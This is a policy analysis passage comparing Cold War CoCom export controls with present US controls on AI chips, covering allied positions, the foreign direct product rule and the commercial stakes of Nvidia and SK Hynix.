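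The favorable reading has good support for supercomputers. *Building on the Basics* judged that the Cold War controls on them had been effective beyond reasonable expectations, with few known cases of a rival secretly getting and using one. Smugglers had more success with smaller computers. This suggests that CoCom's results depended heavily on the product, and that controls worked best when very few companies made it and very few customers had it. Very few companies make AI chips, but many customers have them.

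Chinese AI models are only a short time behind US models, which supports Lind and Mastanduno's view that China is a more capable rival than the Soviet Union was. But their claim that controls may improve China's capabilities is too strong for chips, because Huawei can produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

### The allies then and now

CoCom's members quarreled even though they were military allies facing the same enemy. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. Toshiba Machine at first refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The worst dispute came after Poland declared martial law in 1981, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore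 the American ban.

The United States needs fewer partners to control AI chips, but each is harder to replace. The table shows where the four main partners stood in 2025, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

| Partner | What it supplies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Agreed to limits under heavy American pressure; faces no direct threat from China |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Wary of China militarily, but avoids naming it in its rules and resisted controls on chemicals |
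| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Its companies follow American rules; the government has passed none of its own |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip manufacturing | Fears both Chinese retaliation and being drawn into a war |

These governments have more to lose than CoCom's members did. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, which the Soviet Union couldn't do on this scale. The United States now negotiates with each government separately. When it announced controls on chipmaking equipment before its partners did, Chinese companies used the delay to stock up on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

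Washington does have more leverage than it had in the pipeline dispute. Its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, and nearly every chip factory uses American tools or design software. A foreign chipmaker that ignored the rule could lose equipment it cannot replace. The United States has also used exemptions to keep partners on its side, for example by letting TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix supply their own factories in China with less advanced equipment.

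Using this pressure too often gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. After the United States tightened its rules on satellites, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise keeping the list short. They also oppose a new CoCom, because a formal alliance would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between their main protector and their main customer.

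### What the vendors stand to lose

Computer companies in the 1990s had a commercial interest in looser rules and a strong technical case for them, because the thresholds kept catching products that they sold to ordinary customers everywhere. By contrast, Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to sell a chip that China couldn't get in comparable numbers from anyone else.

Nvidia can also afford to lose these sales more easily than it suggested in its lobbying. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. As long as AI chips are scarce, it can probably sell the same production capacity to other customers. Some of its suppliers are more exposed. The chairman of SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has said the company couldn't recover from giving up the Chinese market.
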